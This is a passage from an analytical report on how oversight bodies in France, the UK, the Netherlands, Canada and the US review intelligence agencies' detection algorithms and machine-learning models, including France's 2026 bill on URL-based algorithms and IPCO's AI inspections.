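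An official commentary on the decision, which Jourda quotes, explains that the ban was not permanent. Parliament itself had to define the permitted data much more precisely, and could not rely solely on the CNCTR to prevent abuse. Legal limits were therefore necessary even when an overseer had full access to an algorithm.

According to a CNCTR report cited by Green members of the Assemblée nationale, the services had not yet put into practice either the use of URLs or the 2024 extension. The Green members argued that it made little sense to widen the technique further before anyone had tried the earlier extensions. In its impact study for the bill, the government had argued that data mainly from traditional telephony is no longer enough because most communications now travel over the internet. The services also want URLs to detect cyberattacks. This may be the stronger argument, because an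 attack can leave a technical pattern in a web address that has nothing to do with anyone's opinions.

The 2026 bill allowed three kinds of URL:

- addresses of pages about the threat, such as a terrorist group's website
- addresses that there are serious reasons to think people use for the threat, such as searches containing revealing keywords
- addresses whose technical features reveal a particular threat, such as a known method of cyberattack

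The opponents who cited the CNIL's request also thought the phrase "serious reasons" was too broad. The keyword example supports their objection, since a journalist or student researching terrorism may type the same words as a recruit.

Under the bill, the CNCTR would also have 30 days to assess a new algorithm, or 45 if the algorithm used URLs, instead of 72 hours. According to Jourda, the commission already takes longer than 72 hours in practice, so the change is smaller than it looks. The CNCTR would also be able to see the data entering an algorithm, not only the data collected after an alert. It could then look for cases the algorithm had missed while the software was running, before the GIC destroyed the data needed to find them.

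The French Parliament was still amending these provisions in May. *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026) followed a Constitutional Council decision of 6 August, and its final rules on algorithms may differ from the May text.

### When is a changed algorithm a new one?

Members of the lower house wanted any important change to an algorithm's design parameters to require full approval again. Jourda's committee voted to remove that clause. It proposed giving the CNCTR seven days to assess each renewal, compared with 24 hours under the existing law and 72 hours in the bill.

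Jourda's reason was that staff often need to make small changes quickly, such as adding a phone number to a list or replacing a web address when attackers move to another one. Waiting 45 days for approval could make an algorithm that detects cyberattacks useless. The CNCTR already separates minor changes, which it only needs to be told about, from larger ones, which require its opinion. Adding a new purpose counts as creating a new algorithm, and so would adding URLs to one that had never used them. Jourda found no sign that this arrangement had caused problems.

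The test for whether a change is minor would be harder to apply to a machine-learning model. Retraining can alter thousands of settings while the purpose and type of data stay the same, so the change might look minor. A better test would be to run the old and retrained models on the same day's traffic. If each raised 100 alerts and only 40 appeared in both sets, the commission should treat the retrained model as new.

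### Can the CNCTR stop an algorithm?

The CNCTR only advises and the prime minister decides, as the Green members objected, but an unfavourable opinion still blocks an algorithm until judges have considered the case. If the prime minister authorises surveillance against the commission's advice, the case goes to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. For most techniques, an urgent procedure lets the surveillance start before the court has ruled, but the law excludes algorithms from it.

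The commission's size may matter more than its formal powers. According to a ten-year review by the CNCTR (2025), the commission had nine members and 22 staff in 2025 and had dealt with 835,744 requests of all kinds in ten years, about 230 a day. In 2025 it gave 447 unfavourable opinions, 0.4 per cent of the total. That low rate is hard to interpret, especially for algorithms, because the services and the commission settle many disagreements during the design work.

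The commission's president told Jourda that the commission was already at capacity and that more algorithms would add to the strain. Close review is manageable for eight algorithms in nine years, but an agency that retrained 50 models every quarter would produce 200 new versions a year.

### What has the UK's Commissioner examined?

British agencies must give the Investigatory Powers Commissioner the information and help that oversight requires, which can include access to their systems. Judicial Commissioners approve warrants, and inspectors may come across a model afterwards, but no British overseer has to assess each algorithm before use, as one does in France.

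IPCO therefore began by deciding which systems it needed to know about. During 2024 it drew up a "Scope of Interest in AI", which it published in March 2025. The document covers AI that agencies use for any of four tasks:

- supporting an application to use surveillance powers
- carrying out surveillance that someone has authorised
- analysing the data obtained
- managing how long the agency keeps that data, who receives it and when to delete it

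IPCO's criteria for AI include operating autonomously, adapting to new information and generating new outputs such as text, images or predictions. Ordinary office software with a built-in AI feature can also qualify. This breadth is useful because an agency may not think of a summarising feature as an AI system, even though an analyst could rely on its summaries to choose which messages to read.

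A random forest that no longer learns from new data, like SKYNET's, would fall within the scope because its scores are predictions. A fixed rule that selected every phone calling a certain number might not, although it would also single people out for attention. The French regime would cover that rule if it ran on a phone company's network, but would not cover a learned model that analysed stored files.

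IPCO mainly wants to know whether AI lets agencies investigate more people and how it changes the intrusion on the privacy of targets and bystanders. Its inspectors gather this information through discussions with the agencies. They can learn this way that a model exists and what staff believe it does, but they can't establish its false-alarm rate.

IPCO's *Carrying out an inspection* explains that inspectors review records and interview staff, either on site or through remote access to an authority's files. When they inspect interception, they also search the agencies' systems to test compliance and see how staff are using intercepted material. Since inspectors can already search these systems, they could presumably run test cases through a model there as well, but IPCO does not describe doing so.

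Members of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Technology Advisory Panel joined inspections at MI5, MI6 and GCHQ in 2024. They went mainly to advise on the technology and widen their experience, so their presence doesn't show that they tested a model. According to Computer Weekly, members have also attended AI workshops at GCHQ, advised on speaker-recognition software and developed training for Judicial Commissioners. Muffy Calder, who chairs the panel, told the magazine that members help inspectors phrase technical questions and understand the answers. When asked how the agencies use AI, she referred the magazine to the agencies. The panel's AI assessment aid contains further questions but is not binding.

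In its report for 2024, IPCO described the new framework and its talks with public authorities but gave no result for any particular model. None of the eight key issues listed at the front of the report is a fault in an AI system. IPCO promised to include an update in its report for 2025.

The Commissioner often sends the prime minister a separate letter about matters too sensitive to publish, but wrote that none was needed for 2024. This makes it less likely that inspectors found a serious fault in a model that year and kept it secret. They may not have looked closely enough to find one, since they were still learning where agencies used AI.

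IPCO also has less money for a growing workload. Its budget for 2025/26 was £15.31 million, about 4 per cent less than the year before. Applications for communications data rose by 31.5 per cent between 2020 and 2024, and Parliament had also asked IPCO to oversee the new rules on bulk datasets. The Commissioner warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections. Technical examination of a model would be an obvious thing to postpone, because no law sets a date for it.

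A legal right of access can also take a long time to enforce. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to give the Commissioner certain documents, the first refusal by any public authority. The Commissioner challenged the decision, and the documents were released in September 2024. The dispute concerned Foreign Office assessments, not AI, but an agency could replace a model several times during a similar delay.

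### Reviews of analytic tools in the Netherlands and Canada

The Netherlands divides oversight between two bodies. The TIB makes binding decisions on whether a minister's permission to use certain powers is lawful. The CTIVD reviews how the intelligence services use those powers and has direct access to their information. The Dutch intelligence law of 2017 explicitly regulates automated data analysis and forbids the services from taking measures against a person based solely on its results.

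In February 2022 the CTIVD published a review of tools that the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services used to search open sources automatically. These tools could combine material from many places, including leaked datasets. The CTIVD concluded that the law did not make such intrusive use foreseeable enough to the public and lacked adequate safeguards. Its findings concerned the tools' legal basis and the data they used, and the review did not measure how often a model wrongly selected someone.

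Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) can see almost any information a federal department holds, except cabinet secrets. It has reviewed how the country's border agency selects air passengers for closer examination. The border agency used "scenarios", combinations of indicators drawn from passengers' travel data, much like the preset criteria in the European passenger cases.

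NSIRA found that the border agency could not consistently justify its choice of indicators, which created a risk of discrimination. The agency's records were also too incomplete for reviewers to verify that every selection had complied with the law. People had written these criteria and could explain them. If NSIRA had been reviewing a learned model, the missing records would have left it with even less evidence.

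### How does legal power compare with practice?

Published findings are an incomplete record of overseers' work. A body may have tested a model but been unable to say so, particularly if naming the model would reveal what an agency looks for. Overseers in other countries may have carried out similar reviews in secret. The table therefore separates what each body is allowed to examine from what it is publicly known to have examined.

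| Oversight body | Power to examine a model | Public evidence of having done so | What secrecy or missing information leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNCTR, France | Direct access to detection algorithms and their parameters | Strong for algorithms, since it reviews parameters before use; none that any was a machine-learning model | How many alerts were wrong, what the algorithms missed and why two of the eight stopped |
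| IPCO, United Kingdom | Can require information and help, including access to systems | Discussions of AI and inspections with technical advisers, but no result for a particular model in its 2024 report | Which models inspectors have seen, and whether they have run any |
| CTIVD, Netherlands | Direct access to the services' information | A review of automated search tools, their data and their legal basis | How often the services' tools select the wrong people |
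| NSIRA, Canada | Access to almost all federal information | A review of the criteria for selecting air passengers | Whether every selection was lawful, because the records were inadequate |
| Inspectors general, United States | Can examine agencies' records and interview staff | Reviews of policies, inventories and documentation | Whether the classified reports include tests of individual models |
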